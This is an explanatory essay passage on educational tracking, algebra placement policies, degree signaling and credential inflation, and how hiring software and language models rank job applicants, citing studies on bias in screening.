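Most research on between-school tracking compares whole countries. Since no country tracks in primary school, researchers can compare how pupils' results change between primary and secondary school in countries that track early and countries that do not. Suppose the gap between richer and poorer pupils grows from 60 to 65 points in countries that do not track early, and from 60 to 75 in those that do. Using a method called difference-in-differences, researchers would attribute the additional 10 points to tracking. They assume that the gap would otherwise have grown equally in both sets of countries.

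The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann made this approach influential in 2006. Other researchers have since repeated it with 21 rounds of the three largest international assessments, covering 75 countries and regions over 20 years. They found strong evidence that tracking widened the gaps between social groups, weaker evidence that it widened the overall spread of scores, and no evidence that it raised average performance. Their estimates varied a good deal between assessments because the number of countries to compare is limited, so a result from a single assessment deserves little trust.

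Terrin and Triventi combined 53 analyses from 2000 to 2021, some of which covered within-school tracking. They expressed effects in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. An effect of 0.1 would move a pupil from the middle to about the 54th percentile. The average effect of tracking on achievement was -0.063, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average effect on inequality was 0.117 and statistically significant. The inequality figure combines studies of how widely scores spread with studies of how strongly family background predicts them, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

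The sociologist Hartmut Esser reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2020 he and a colleague, Seuring, compared 13 of Germany's 16 states by how strictly they track pupils, for example by whether parents must follow a teacher's recommendation. Esser reports that strict tracking is associated with higher achievement, especially among weaker pupils, and does not increase the influence of family background.

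Heisig and Matthewes (2022) reanalyzed the data in *No Evidence that Strict Educational Tracking Improves Student Performance through Classroom Homogeneity*. If strict tracking works by making classes more uniform, pupils in more uniform classes should learn more, but the reanalysis found no such relationship. Pupils in the stricter states were also already ahead in fifth grade, when tracking had just begun.

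Esser counts this early lead in achievement at the end of primary school among the benefits of strict sorting, presumably because children work harder when marks decide their next school. Heisig and Matthewes accept that anticipation may explain the lead, but other differences between the states may also explain it, and neither explanation would show that pupils learn more in sorted classes. Bach and Fischer, who studied tracking in Germany as an incentive to work harder, found that stronger incentives reduced children's well-being and their intrinsic motivation to study.

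Esser and Seuring replied in 2023, and the argument continues. But all the states they compared track early, so even if they are right about strictness, their data can't show whether tracking is better than keeping children together. Matthewes (2021), in *Better Together?*, gets closer to that question. In every German state, about 40 percent of pupils leave for academic schools after primary school. Some states immediately divide the rest between two other types of school, while others teach them together for two more years. Matthewes compared these pupils' progress before and after the split and found that the extra time together improved their results. The academic-school pupils had already left in both cases, so this is evidence against a second early division but doesn't test the first.

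### Experiments and cutoffs inside schools

Studies of grouping within a school are often more favorable. The best known is an experiment in western Kenya that Duflo and colleagues used to test their model. In 2005, 140 primary schools received money for an extra first-grade teacher, and 121 of them used it to split their only first-grade class in two. Sixty of these schools, chosen at random, put the higher-scoring children in one class and the lower-scoring children in the other. The other 61 assigned children to the two classes at random. All 121 schools had gained a teacher, so any difference between the two sets of schools should come from the sorting.

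After 18 months, scores were 0.14 standard deviations higher in the schools that sorted, or 0.18 after adjusting for the children's starting scores and other characteristics. The top half gained 0.19 and the bottom half 0.16. The advantage was still there a year after the sorting ended.

Children just above the dividing line had much stronger classmates than those just below it, yet Duflo and colleagues detected no difference in their final scores. They argue that the upper class's teacher aimed further above these children's level, which offset the benefit of better classmates. Kenyan teachers have reason to aim high, because any incentives they face depend on an exam at the end of eighth grade, and many weaker pupils drop out before then. The researchers expect similar results in most developing countries, where teachers also focus on the strongest pupils. They are less sure about places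 such as the United States, where federal policy has at times pushed schools to attend to low scorers.

The best American evidence comes from a large district that in 2004 began requiring a separate class in fourth or fifth grade wherever a school had at least one gifted child. State law defined gifted children as those with an IQ of at least 130, or 116 for poor children and English learners, so most schools had only a handful. The remaining seats went to the children with the highest scores on the previous year's state tests. *Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) compared children who just got one of these seats with children who just missed. Black and Hispanic children gained about 0.5 standard deviations in reading and mathematics, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and the gains lasted until at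 least sixth grade. White children gained little or nothing.

This comparison would exaggerate the benefit if the children left in ordinary classes suffered from losing their strongest classmates. So Card and Giuliano also compared year groups that had a few gifted children, and therefore a special class, with year groups at similar schools that had none. They found no effect on the children outside the class. Better teachers and stronger classmates explained only about a tenth of the gain. This is not surprising, since white children had the same teachers and classmates and did not benefit. Card and Giuliano suggest that low expectations from teachers and pressure from other children had been holding able minority pupils back in ordinary classes. They have indirect evidence for this, such as changes in absences and suspensions, but did not measure expectations directly.

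An older and much larger body of research finds that the form of grouping matters. *What One Hundred Years of Research Says* (Steenbergen-Hu, Makel and Olszewski-Kubilius, 2016) combined 13 earlier reviews. Dividing a year group into high, middle and low classes had almost no effect on achievement (effect sizes of 0.04 to 0.06). The effects were larger for small groups within a class (0.19 to 0.30), for teaching a subject to children from different grades who were at the same level (0.26), and for special programs for gifted children (0.37). The effects were similar for high, middle and low achievers.

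In Texas, Antonovics and colleagues found that tracking helped high scorers slightly and did not generally affect the later scores of low scorers. A pupil who started at the 75th percentile would end up 0.6 percentile points higher if middle-school tracking increased by one standard deviation. But five years after third grade, low scorers from more heavily tracked schools were less likely to be taking mathematics above the eighth-grade level. Test scores alone would not show this difference, which matters because the courses pupils can take next depend on the course they are in, not on their scores.

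### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "tracking" for quite different arrangements. The Kenyan schools kept the national curriculum in both classes, and the sorting stopped after 18 months. The American classes for high achievers used the same textbooks and state tests as ordinary classes. German children enter schools with different curricula that lead to different certificates. Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues deliberately left out permanent tracks that restrict a pupil's later path, the kind most critics of tracking object to.

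Early sorting may therefore do harm mainly when it is also long-lasting. The Kenyan children were the youngest in any of these studies, and sorting did them no visible harm. A ten-year-old placed in the wrong German school would have to catch up on years of different lessons before a transfer made sense. This is an inference from comparing studies, since nobody has randomly assigned children to temporary and permanent tracks.

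Studies also differ in what they compare. Card and Giuliano measured the effect on children of getting a seat in a special class. In a typical school the class took about a fifth of the year group, so the other classes changed very little. International comparisons measure how a whole system affects everyone, including the effects of unequal funding, teachers moving to the higher track and parents maneuvering for places. A particular class could help the children in it while a system of separate schools increases inequality.

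*Four decades of research on the effects of detracking reform* (2009), a review of 15 studies, found that low achievers did better in mixed classes and that other pupils did about the same. It recommends detracking especially where lower-track classes have had fewer resources. Only four of the studies were experiments, and their results varied widely.

### San Francisco delays algebra and brings it back

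In the United States the dispute has centered on Algebra I. Reformers in the 1990s and 2000s wanted more pupils to take it early, and California raised the share of eighth graders in the course from 16 percent in 1999 to 65 percent in 2013. According to Dee and Huffaker's summary of the research on such policies, well-prepared pupils gained, while weaker ones generally did worse than if they had waited.

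San Francisco tried the reverse in 2014, when its school board decided to keep nearly everyone in the same math course until ninth grade and to stop offering Algebra I before then. Many pupils, disproportionately Black and Hispanic, had been repeating Algebra I. Among students who started high school in 2012, 5 percent of Black students and 7 percent of Hispanic students took Advanced Placement calculus, a college-level course, while white and Asian students took it at several times those rates.

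Researchers who followed six year groups through the change found that enrollment in Advanced Placement mathematics at first fell by six percentage points, or 15 percent. Most of the fall was among Asian and Pacific Islander students and in calculus courses. Enrollment partly recovered as more students found other ways to get ahead, such as taking a course that combined Algebra II with precalculus. Large gaps between ethnic groups remained. The district had postponed the sorting by a few years without much changing who reached the top courses.

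Parents who feared for their children's college applications campaigned against the policy, and some sued. In 2024 voters backed ending it by a wide margin. *A New Approach to Algebra in 8th Grade* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the district then tried two replacements. Some schools put eighth graders into Algebra I, and others let them take it as an elective on top of ordinary eighth-grade mathematics. Dee and Huffaker found that pupils who took both courses gained almost a full year of learning over similar pupils who took only the ordinary one. Those who took only Algebra I gained nothing by comparison, and more of them had to repeat it.

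The pupils who took both courses had twice as much mathematics, so the result may reflect the extra teaching time as much as the timing of algebra. They had also chosen the extra class, and researchers can never be sure they have fully adjusted for that choice. In March 2026 the board voted to offer Algebra I at every middle school, and most schools will use a version of the double course.

### Mixed classes with extra help for teachers

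Sequoia's district took a different approach, which gave Dee and Huffaker a rare randomized test of detracking. In 2019, schools randomly assigned about half of 1,039 ninth graders to mixed Algebra I classes. The rest took the course the placement rule indicated: Algebra Readiness for pupils below grade level, Algebra I plus a second mathematics class for those nearly at grade level, or ordinary Algebra I. The detracking was only partial, because the top third of the year group, who were ready for geometry or beyond, stayed in their own classes.

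When the district mixed the pupils, it also gave their teachers about 15 full days of training, an extra planning period every day, coaching, and a partner teacher at their school. These teachers could set their own pace, whereas teachers of the ordinary course followed a schedule built around one textbook.

Two years later, on the eleventh-grade state test, pupils in the mixed classes who had started below grade level scored 0.19 to 0.20 standard deviations higher than similar pupils assigned to Algebra Readiness. That is roughly a year of learning at that age, when scores rise slowly. Stronger pupils in the mixed classes scored no worse than they would have otherwise. About half of the below-level pupils had to repeat Algebra I or take a bridging course, and the rest went straight on to geometry. Overall, 21 percent of the below-level pupils passed Algebra II, compared with 9 percent of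 the control group. They also missed less school and were more likely to stay in the district.

The study included only 165 below-level pupils, 67 of them in the mixed classes. After a correction for testing three groups at once, the gain in scores just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059 in the more favorable model). Most of the eight teachers had volunteered, although the gain was no smaller at a school where the teachers had not. Dee and Huffaker also can't tell how much of the gain came from harder material, new classmates or better teaching, because the pupils got all three together.

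Pupils nearly at grade level benefited less from the change. Their mathematics scores did not fall, but they did worse on the state English test, and there was weak evidence that fewer graduated on time. When they joined a mixed class, they lost a second mathematics class, the same kind of extra time that helped the San Francisco pupils.

The program cost about $264,000, or $3,950 for each below-level pupil in it. The researchers estimate that each dollar raised test scores about six times as much as a dollar added to general school spending would.

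The weakest pupils gained in both Sequoia and Kenya, although the Sequoia district mixed pupils and the Kenyan schools separated them. In both places, these pupils got teaching closer to their level without a reduced curriculum. Splitting the Kenyan class made the teacher's job easier, while Sequoia paid for its teachers to do a harder job. A district that detracks without paying for this has much less reason to expect Sequoia's results.

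### Placing pupils by rule

A district can also keep its advanced classes and change how pupils get in. According to Education Next's *How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students*, more than 12 percent of Asian and almost 8 percent of white pupils in the United States are in gifted programs, compared with 4 percent of Hispanic and 3 percent of Black pupils. Part of the difference arises before testing, because in many places children are tested only if a parent or teacher suggests it.

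Broward County, a Florida school district, began screening every child for its gifted programs instead of relying on parents and teachers to suggest candidates. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, found large increases in the share of poor and minority children in the programs, although the entry standard had not changed. K-12 Dive reports that the rate among disadvantaged pupils rose by 180 percent. Parents and teachers had been overlooking children who met the existing standard, including girls and children still learning English.

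Broward suspended the screening in 2010 to save money, and the disparities returned to their old size, the economist Susan Dynarski writes in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*. This is good evidence that relying on referrals was excluding qualified children.

Finding more gifted children is only worthwhile if the programs help them. *Does Gifted Education Work?* (Card and Giuliano, 2014) found no gain in test scores for children who only just met the IQ threshold. But the programs may have benefits that test scores don't measure. *Can Gifted Education Help Higher-Ability Boys from Disadvantaged Backgrounds?* (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2024) found that gifted status raised college entry by around 50 percent among disadvantaged boys near the threshold, again with no effect on standardized tests. The effect on girls was small.

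Dallas applied the same idea to algebra. Until 2019, getting into advanced sixth-grade mathematics often depended on a parent or teacher pushing for it. The district then began enrolling every fifth grader who scored above 1625 on the state mathematics test, roughly the top half of pupils statewide, unless the family opted out. The advanced course leads to Algebra I in eighth grade. *Closing the Gaps* (Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller, 2025) estimated the effect by comparing Dallas with a weighted combination of three similar Texas districts. The share of pupils taking Algebra I before high school rose from 23.6 to 37 percent, or about 1,600 more pupils.

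The rule was the same for everyone, but the groups did not benefit equally.

| Group | Met the fifth-grade benchmark | Estimated rise in the share taking Algebra I before high school |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic pupils | 59% | 16.4 points |
| White pupils | 72% | 6.8 points |
| Black pupils | 38% | 5.8 points |

The gap between Hispanic and white pupils narrowed by nearly 10 percentage points, while the gap between Black and white pupils widened by about one point, a change small enough to be chance. Measured as a ratio, however, the gap between Black and white pupils narrowed. Before the policy, 15.7 percent of Black pupils and 45.2 percent of white pupils took the course early, an impact ratio of 35 percent. Adding the estimated gains raises those rates to about 21.5 and 52 percent, and the ratio to 41 percent.

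The gap between Black and white pupils stayed large on either measure, mainly because Black pupils met the benchmark at about half the rate of white pupils. Automatic enrollment helps children who meet the benchmark but have no one to advocate for them, but it doesn't help those whose first five years of school left them below 1625. Vargas Castaño and colleagues add that qualified Black pupils were more likely to leave the district before eighth grade, and that Hispanic and white pupils who missed the benchmark were more likely than Black pupils to reach early algebra by another route.

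Ranking pupils within each school can include more children without lowering the required score in every school. The classes for high achievers that Card and Giuliano studied used this method. Black and Hispanic children made up 58 percent of the district's fourth graders, 40 percent of those it classed as gifted, and 50 percent of the children in these classes. The district's schools were highly segregated, so the top scorers in many of them were Black or Hispanic. With this method, a child may miss a seat at one school with a score that would have earned one at another, which some parents will call unfair. But the children who got in gained a great deal, so there is little sign that the classes were too hard for them.

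San Francisco's new plan uses a single cutoff, as Dallas does. Eighth graders with high enough scores on seventh-grade tests will go into the double mathematics course automatically. Those who score lower can still choose Algebra I as an elective, but they or their parents will have to ask for it. Schwartz reports that at the schools that tried out the elective, only 13 percent of pupils from underrepresented minorities met the criteria for automatic placement.

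## Credentials as entry requirements for later contests

A college looks at the mathematics course on a pupil's transcript, and an employer later looks at the name of the degree. Each accepts the previous selector's decision as evidence, including its mistakes. At the imaginary college, the applicant admitted with 71 marks was only slightly more likely to be the better mathematician than the one rejected with 70. A few years later, an employer who asks for a mathematics degree will interview only the first.

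The employer may still be right to prefer the graduate. The course may have taught useful skills, which economists call human capital. Or it may have taught nothing useful, and the degree only signals that its holder was already able and persistent.

### A requirement that sorts without teaching

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a degree could raise pay even if the course taught nothing. The model has two types of worker, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much schooling each has. The cost of y units of schooling is y for the less productive worker and y/2 for the more productive one. This cost includes time and effort as well as money, so it is lower for someone who finds exams easy.

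Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling, y*, is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Schooling short of y* earns nothing, and schooling beyond it earns nothing more, so each worker gets either none or exactly y*. Their choices are:

- The less productive worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y* with it, and so stays out if y* is more than 1.
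- The more productive worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y*/2 with it, and so enrolls if y* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types of worker. At 1.5, for example, schooling would leave the less productive worker with 0.5 instead of 1, and the more productive worker with 1.25 instead of 1. The employer then finds that the workers with schooling are worth 2, as it expected, and has no reason to change the requirement.

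A schooling requirement of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1, but it leaves the more productive workers with 1.05 instead of 1.45 after they pay for the schooling. Everyone can end up worse off than with no schooling. If the two types are equally common and the employer can't distinguish them, everyone earns the average, 1.5. Once schooling separates them, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for it. The more productive can gain only if they are a minority, because only then is the average wage below 1.5.

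Spence accepted the objection that society benefits from putting the right people in the right jobs, so whether the schooling is wasteful depends on what other ways of sorting people are available. But a requirement can persist without sorting anyone. If the employer pays 1 to people without schooling and the average of 1.5 to people with it, both types will meet any requirement below 0.5, and the employer learns nothing from it.

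In the model, employers could also settle on a schooling requirement of 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, even if the two groups had the same abilities and schooling costs and no employer was prejudiced. Productive women would then need more schooling than equally productive men to prove their productivity, and each group's results would keep confirming what employers believed about it.

This sorting depends on schooling costing productive people less. If wealth lowers the cost instead, a degree indicates wealth. With a requirement of 1.5, a less productive worker whose parents cut the cost to y/2 would enroll, while a productive worker who paid the full y would not.

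### Evidence on what a degree adds

On the human-capital account, which Gary Becker and other economists developed in the 1960s, graduates earn more because their education made them more productive. Signaling also predicts that they earn more, so we can't use the difference in pay to choose between the accounts. The choice matters for policy because if college teaches valuable skills, more places would let the ninety rejected applicants learn them, but if it mostly sorts people, more places may only lead employers to ask for a higher degree.

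One way to test whether a degree acts as a signal is to compare the final year of a course with earlier years. If pay reflects only what students learn, each year completed should raise it by a similar amount, but if employers also reward the degree itself, the final year should raise it more. In *Degrees Matter* (1996), Jaeger and Page found a large extra return to finishing, often called the sheepskin effect. It made up about a quarter of the return to 16 years of education, and more than half of the return to completing 16 years rather than 12. However, people who leave just before graduating may have been failing their courses or had other troubles that also reduce their pay.

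Clark and Martorell avoided much of this problem in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014). They compared American students who barely passed the exam required for a diploma with students who barely failed, and found that the diploma made little difference to earnings. In *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED* (2000), Tyler, Murnane and Willett studied the GED, a certificate for people who leave high school without a diploma. Because states set different pass marks, they could compare people with the same score, some of whom got the certificate and some of whom didn't. They found that the certificate raised young white dropouts' earnings by 10 to 19 percent, but found no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts. Neither study is about college degrees, which employers ask for more often.

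Signaling theory also predicts that people will respond to each other's schooling. When a state makes the weakest pupils stay in school longer, those just above them must also stay longer to stand out. Lang and Kropp, in *Human Capital Versus Sorting* (1986), found that after American states raised the school-leaving age, even pupils whom the new laws did not directly affect stayed longer.

There is also good evidence that schooling changes people. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), combined studies covering over 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. A degree's value therefore probably comes partly from what schooling adds and partly from what the degree signals about the graduate, but the evidence doesn't settle how much comes from each. Employers can profitably hire graduates without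 knowing, and any mistake harms the people they turn away.

### Credential inflation

A degree is partly a positional good, so it loses some of its value when more people get one. Fred Hirsch described applicants as standing in a line for jobs, and giving everyone more education doesn't change their order. Employers can then raise the education requirement for a job that hasn't become any harder, which people usually call credential inflation.

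In *The Credential Society* (1979), the sociologist Randall Collins argued that people learn most job skills at work, and that occupations use credentials to keep outsiders away from well-paid positions and to recruit people who share their culture. In a 1971 article, Collins cited an estimate that the shift toward more skilled kinds of work explained only about 15 percent of the rise in American workers' education during the twentieth century. The rest came from people having more schooling than their predecessors in the same kinds of jobs.

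That figure would not show inflation if the jobs had become harder, and some have. Fuller, Raman and colleagues, in *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, note that graphic designers now need programming skills and salespeople must use specialized software. But they also found that most companies add new requirements to old job descriptions without removing any.

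Another possible objection is that graduates' pay has risen. Markovits reports in *Schooling in the Age of Human Capital* that the lifetime value of a bachelor's degree, after tuition, is nearly three times what it was in 1965, although far more people now have one. This suggests that degrees are not simply becoming worthless, and that employers' need for skills grew faster than the supply of graduates. However, the value of a degree is measured against the pay of people without one, so it also rises when graduates take jobs that others used to get. Markovits himself sees the competition for degrees as one that never ends, even for rich families.

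A better test of credential inflation is whether requirements change when the work does not. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance found in *Upskilling* (2020) that American employers asked for more education and experience when unemployment was high, even for the same job titles. High unemployment doesn't make the work harder, so at least part of the increase came from employers taking advantage of having more applicants. The case for credential inflation would be much weaker if requirements had changed only when the work did, or if graduates clearly did the same jobs better than other people.

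### Degrees as automatic filters

Employers also use degree requirements because they have too many applications to read. According to Fuller and colleagues, the average corporate job advertisement attracted about 120 applicants in the early 2010s and 250 by the end of the decade, while companies typically interviewed four to six. Recruitment software can instantly remove everyone without a degree, whatever else is on their résumés.

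Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. More than 90 percent said they used recruitment software to first filter or rank candidates. This apparently counts only companies that had such software, since the share that had it ranged from 54 percent in Germany to 75 percent in the United States. For skilled jobs, 88 percent agreed that the process rejected qualified people who did not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94 percent agreed for jobs requiring less education. These are executives' impressions, and they cover every kind of criterion, including gaps in employment, so they don't show how many people a degree filter alone excludes.

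The report is best known for its estimate that the United States has 27 million "hidden workers." The Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage?* (2021) described them as people who could capably fill open jobs but whose applications "usually go straight to the rejection pile." The estimate does not measure that. Fuller and colleagues built it from government survey data in three steps:

| Step | Whom it covers | Running total |
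|---|---|---|
| Starting group | Part-timers held back by economic conditions, the long-term unemployed, and people outside the workforce who want a job | 12.3 million |
| Likely movers | Other part-timers and people outside the workforce, in the numbers that usually move into full-time work within a year | 21.6 million |
| Hypothetical movers | Those who would also move if gender, family income, disability and caring duties did not reduce their chances | 27.4 million |

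Of the people in the final total, 63 percent already have part-time jobs, and only 1.2 million are long-term unemployed. Many of the others are ill, retired or caring for relatives. The calculation doesn't include job applications or rejections. The total is an estimate of how many more people might work full-time under better conditions, and removing degree filters would help only some of them.

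### When employers drop the requirement

Many employers have promised to hire for skills instead of degrees. More than 20 state governors have done so for public jobs, according to Brookings' *There's more to skills-based hiring than just removing degree requirements*. In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) checked whether companies that removed degree requirements then hired different people.

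Employers that dropped degree requirements mostly did not hire many more workers without degrees. According to Kinni (2024), in *This Week in Leadership, March 25, 2024*, the number of roles for which employers dropped a degree requirement rose fourfold between 2014 and 2023. But in a sample of 11,300 such roles, the share of workers hired without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Sigelman and colleagues estimated that the change affected fewer than one in 700 hires in 2023, because these roles were a small part of the labor market. Higher Ed Dive reports that about 45 percent of the companies that announced a new policy did not change their hiring in practice. Some others made progress and then lost ground.

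Dropping a degree requirement lets more people be considered, but a manager who has 250 applications can still prefer the graduates. Korn Ferry's *Skills-Based Hiring* describes managers who resist the change because they have degrees themselves and so do the best performers on their teams. Spence's model explains why experience may not correct them. If a manager hires only graduates, everyone on the team who does well will have a degree, and the manager never sees how anyone else would have done.

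HRTechEdge's *Most Hiring Managers Love Skills-First Hiring* describes similar findings from a more recent study by the polling firm Ipsos and OneTen, a nonprofit that promotes careers for people without four-year degrees. Managers widely supported skills-first hiring but did not practice it consistently. An employer who stops relying on degrees needs other evidence of skill, and collecting it takes more work than reading one line of a résumé.

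### When anyone can write a good application

Employers have recently lost an inexpensive alternative to credentials. A cover letter written for a particular job used to work as a signal because careful workers were more willing to make the effort. Generative AI now writes such letters in seconds, so they take almost no effort from any applicant and no longer separate the two types of worker in Spence's model.

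*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this change on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short remote jobs. It covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. A language model scored the applications from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the writer had read the job description and responded to it. The website also recorded how long workers spent on each application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

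Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their application letters wrote better-tailored ones, and those who were hired were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. By 2024 the equivalent price cut had fallen to $15, and a tailored letter no longer predicted that the job would be finished well. Letters from the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT.

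To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and simulated it as if letters carried no information at all. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to compare. Employers were almost no worse off, because they paid 5 percent less.

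In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced an AI tool for writing application letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million applications from that year and found that the link between a tailored letter and an employer's reply fell by 52 percent after the tool was introduced. The link fell by 36 percent even for letters written without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own letters benefited less from tailoring them. The study found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs over the few months it covered.

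Employers turned instead to workers' records on the website. The link between getting a reply and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, became 22 percent stronger. A reputation is harder to fake than a letter, and Galdin and Silbert found that it helped predict a five-star result. But they estimated that reputation and the other visible facts about workers explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. The change is hardest on newcomers, who can't earn a reputation until somebody hires them. Of the workers who applied for the coding jobs after ChatGPT's release, 84 percent applied at least once in that period when they had never been hired on the site.

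## How hiring software ranks job applicants

An employer who learns little from application letters still has to choose a handful of people to interview from 250 applicants, and usually uses software for the first part of the process. Suppose a bookkeeper with eight years' experience applies to run a company's payroll. Her application goes through several steps before a person reads it.

### From the advertisement to the shortlist

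Advertising platforms influence who applies for a job by choosing who sees the ad. They choose partly by what it costs to reach each person, so an employer can reach mostly men without meaning to. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found in 2019 that an ad for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men because other advertisers paid more to reach women. Comparing applicants' selection rates won't reveal this problem, since people who never saw the ad are not among the applicants.

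The applicant then answers knockout questions on the application form, such as whether she has the right to work in the country, and the software rejects anyone who gives a disqualifying answer. Degree filters work the same way, applying one rule to everyone but excluding a larger share of groups in which fewer people have degrees.

Next, the software parses her résumé, extracting job titles, dates, skills and qualifications from the text. An unusual career or layout can cause errors. If the parser misses the bookkeeper's three years of self-employment, every later step will be based on five years of experience instead of eight.

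The software then compares her résumé with the job description. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe a typical method. (Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.) A model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a is the résumé's list and b is the job description's, the match is their cosine similarity:

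similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom corrects for the overall size of the numbers. A result close to 1 means the texts are about much the same things. The bookkeeper can therefore raise her score by using the advertisement's wording, and a better bookkeeper who describes the work differently may score lower.

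Her name, clubs and languages are also part of the text and can shift the numbers slightly. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) reports a simulation that gave all the candidates in a pool the same name, then changed it to another name for all of them. Their qualifications stayed the same, but a different candidate ranked first in 17 percent of pools of 10 and 45.5 percent of pools of 50. This shows how little it takes to reorder candidates whose scores are close together. It can't show that either name was an advantage, since everyone in the pool shared it.

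Some systems rank applicants on the match alone, and others add test results or a prediction of how well each person will do the job. Recruiters then read the list from the top, so the bookkeeper's position determines her exposure, meaning the attention she can expect. Li, Raymond and Bergman's *Hiring as Exploration* (2025) cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. If the bookkeeper is in 150th place, she may not get even that much time, although nobody decided to reject her.

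### What the software learns to predict

Software that learns from past hiring decisions tends to repeat them. The best-known example is a tool that Amazon built and then abandoned, as Reuters reported in 2018. Most of the people in its training data were men, and it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's." *Invisible Filters* (2025) gives the example of a résumé that mentions a women's chess club. Deleting that word would not have solved the problem, because many other details of a résumé differ between men and women.

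An employer can instead train the software on how well people performed after they were hired. The software then no longer copies the recruiters, but the employer only knows how the people it hired performed. A manager who hires only graduates has the same problem. The performance ratings can also be biased. Li and colleagues cite evidence that managers wrongly rate women as having less potential.

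An employer can use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, without training it. The employer writes an instruction, such as to score each résumé from 1 to 10 for a payroll job. The scores depend on the text the model learned from and on its developer's later training, and they may not have been checked against anyone's performance at work.

Li and colleagues chose a target between recruiters' choices and job performance, namely whether an applicant would be hired if the company interviewed them. They used records from a Fortune 500 company that was hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science, and compared its recruiters with two algorithms. The standard algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The other one, which they call exploration-based, also gave credit for uncertainty:

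ranking score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

For example, suppose the algorithm gives a typical applicant a 20 percent chance and a bonus of only 3 points, because it has data on many similar people. It gives an applicant with an unfamiliar background an 18 percent chance and a bonus of 10 points. The unfamiliar applicant ranks higher, at 28 to 23. The algorithm learns from the outcome of the interview, so the bonus for later applicants with that background shrinks. A college that allows for noise in the usual way does the opposite, because it assumes applicants it can't measure well are close to average.

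| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration-based algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard algorithm found the most people the company would hire, but it more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. The exploration-based algorithm's success rate was five percentage points lower, but still far higher than the recruiters'. Both algorithms also chose more women than the recruiters did.

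These results are estimates from old records, and the company did not use either algorithm to choose interviewees. Nobody knows whether it would have hired the applicants it never interviewed, so Li and colleagues inferred this from similar applicants whom it did interview. That would be misleading if the recruiters had noticed strengths that the data leave out, but they had only the résumés to judge by. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could compare strict recruiters with lenient ones. The applicants whom strict recruiters chose did no better in the later stages, so the recruiters don't seem to have been noticing such strengths.

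Being hired is also an imperfect measure of how well someone does the job, and the interviewers may have been biased. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of the people hired. In this group, their algorithms' scores matched later performance more closely than the scores from a model that imitated the recruiters.

### How human recruiters treat the same résumé

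A person would not necessarily read the bookkeeper's application more fairly. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American employers and varied the applicants' characteristics at random. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of being contacted by the employer by 2.1 percentage points compared with a distinctively white name.

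The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. An employer one standard deviation below the average would have almost no gap, while one that far above it would have a gap of 4 points. Kline and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women on average, but this was partly because some companies favored men and others favored women. An applicant rejected by one biased employer can apply to another, but this helps less if many employers use the same software.

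The experiment recorded whether the company replied, so the gap reflects any screening software the company used as well as human decisions. Still, people discriminated before such software existed. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2004 that résumés with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names.

### Language models as screeners

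Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models, changing the name on a résumé to see whether the answer changes. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three embedding models to match résumés to jobs in an influential early study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). The models significantly favored white-associated names in 85 percent of the comparisons and female-associated names in only 11 percent, and names associated with Black men did worst.

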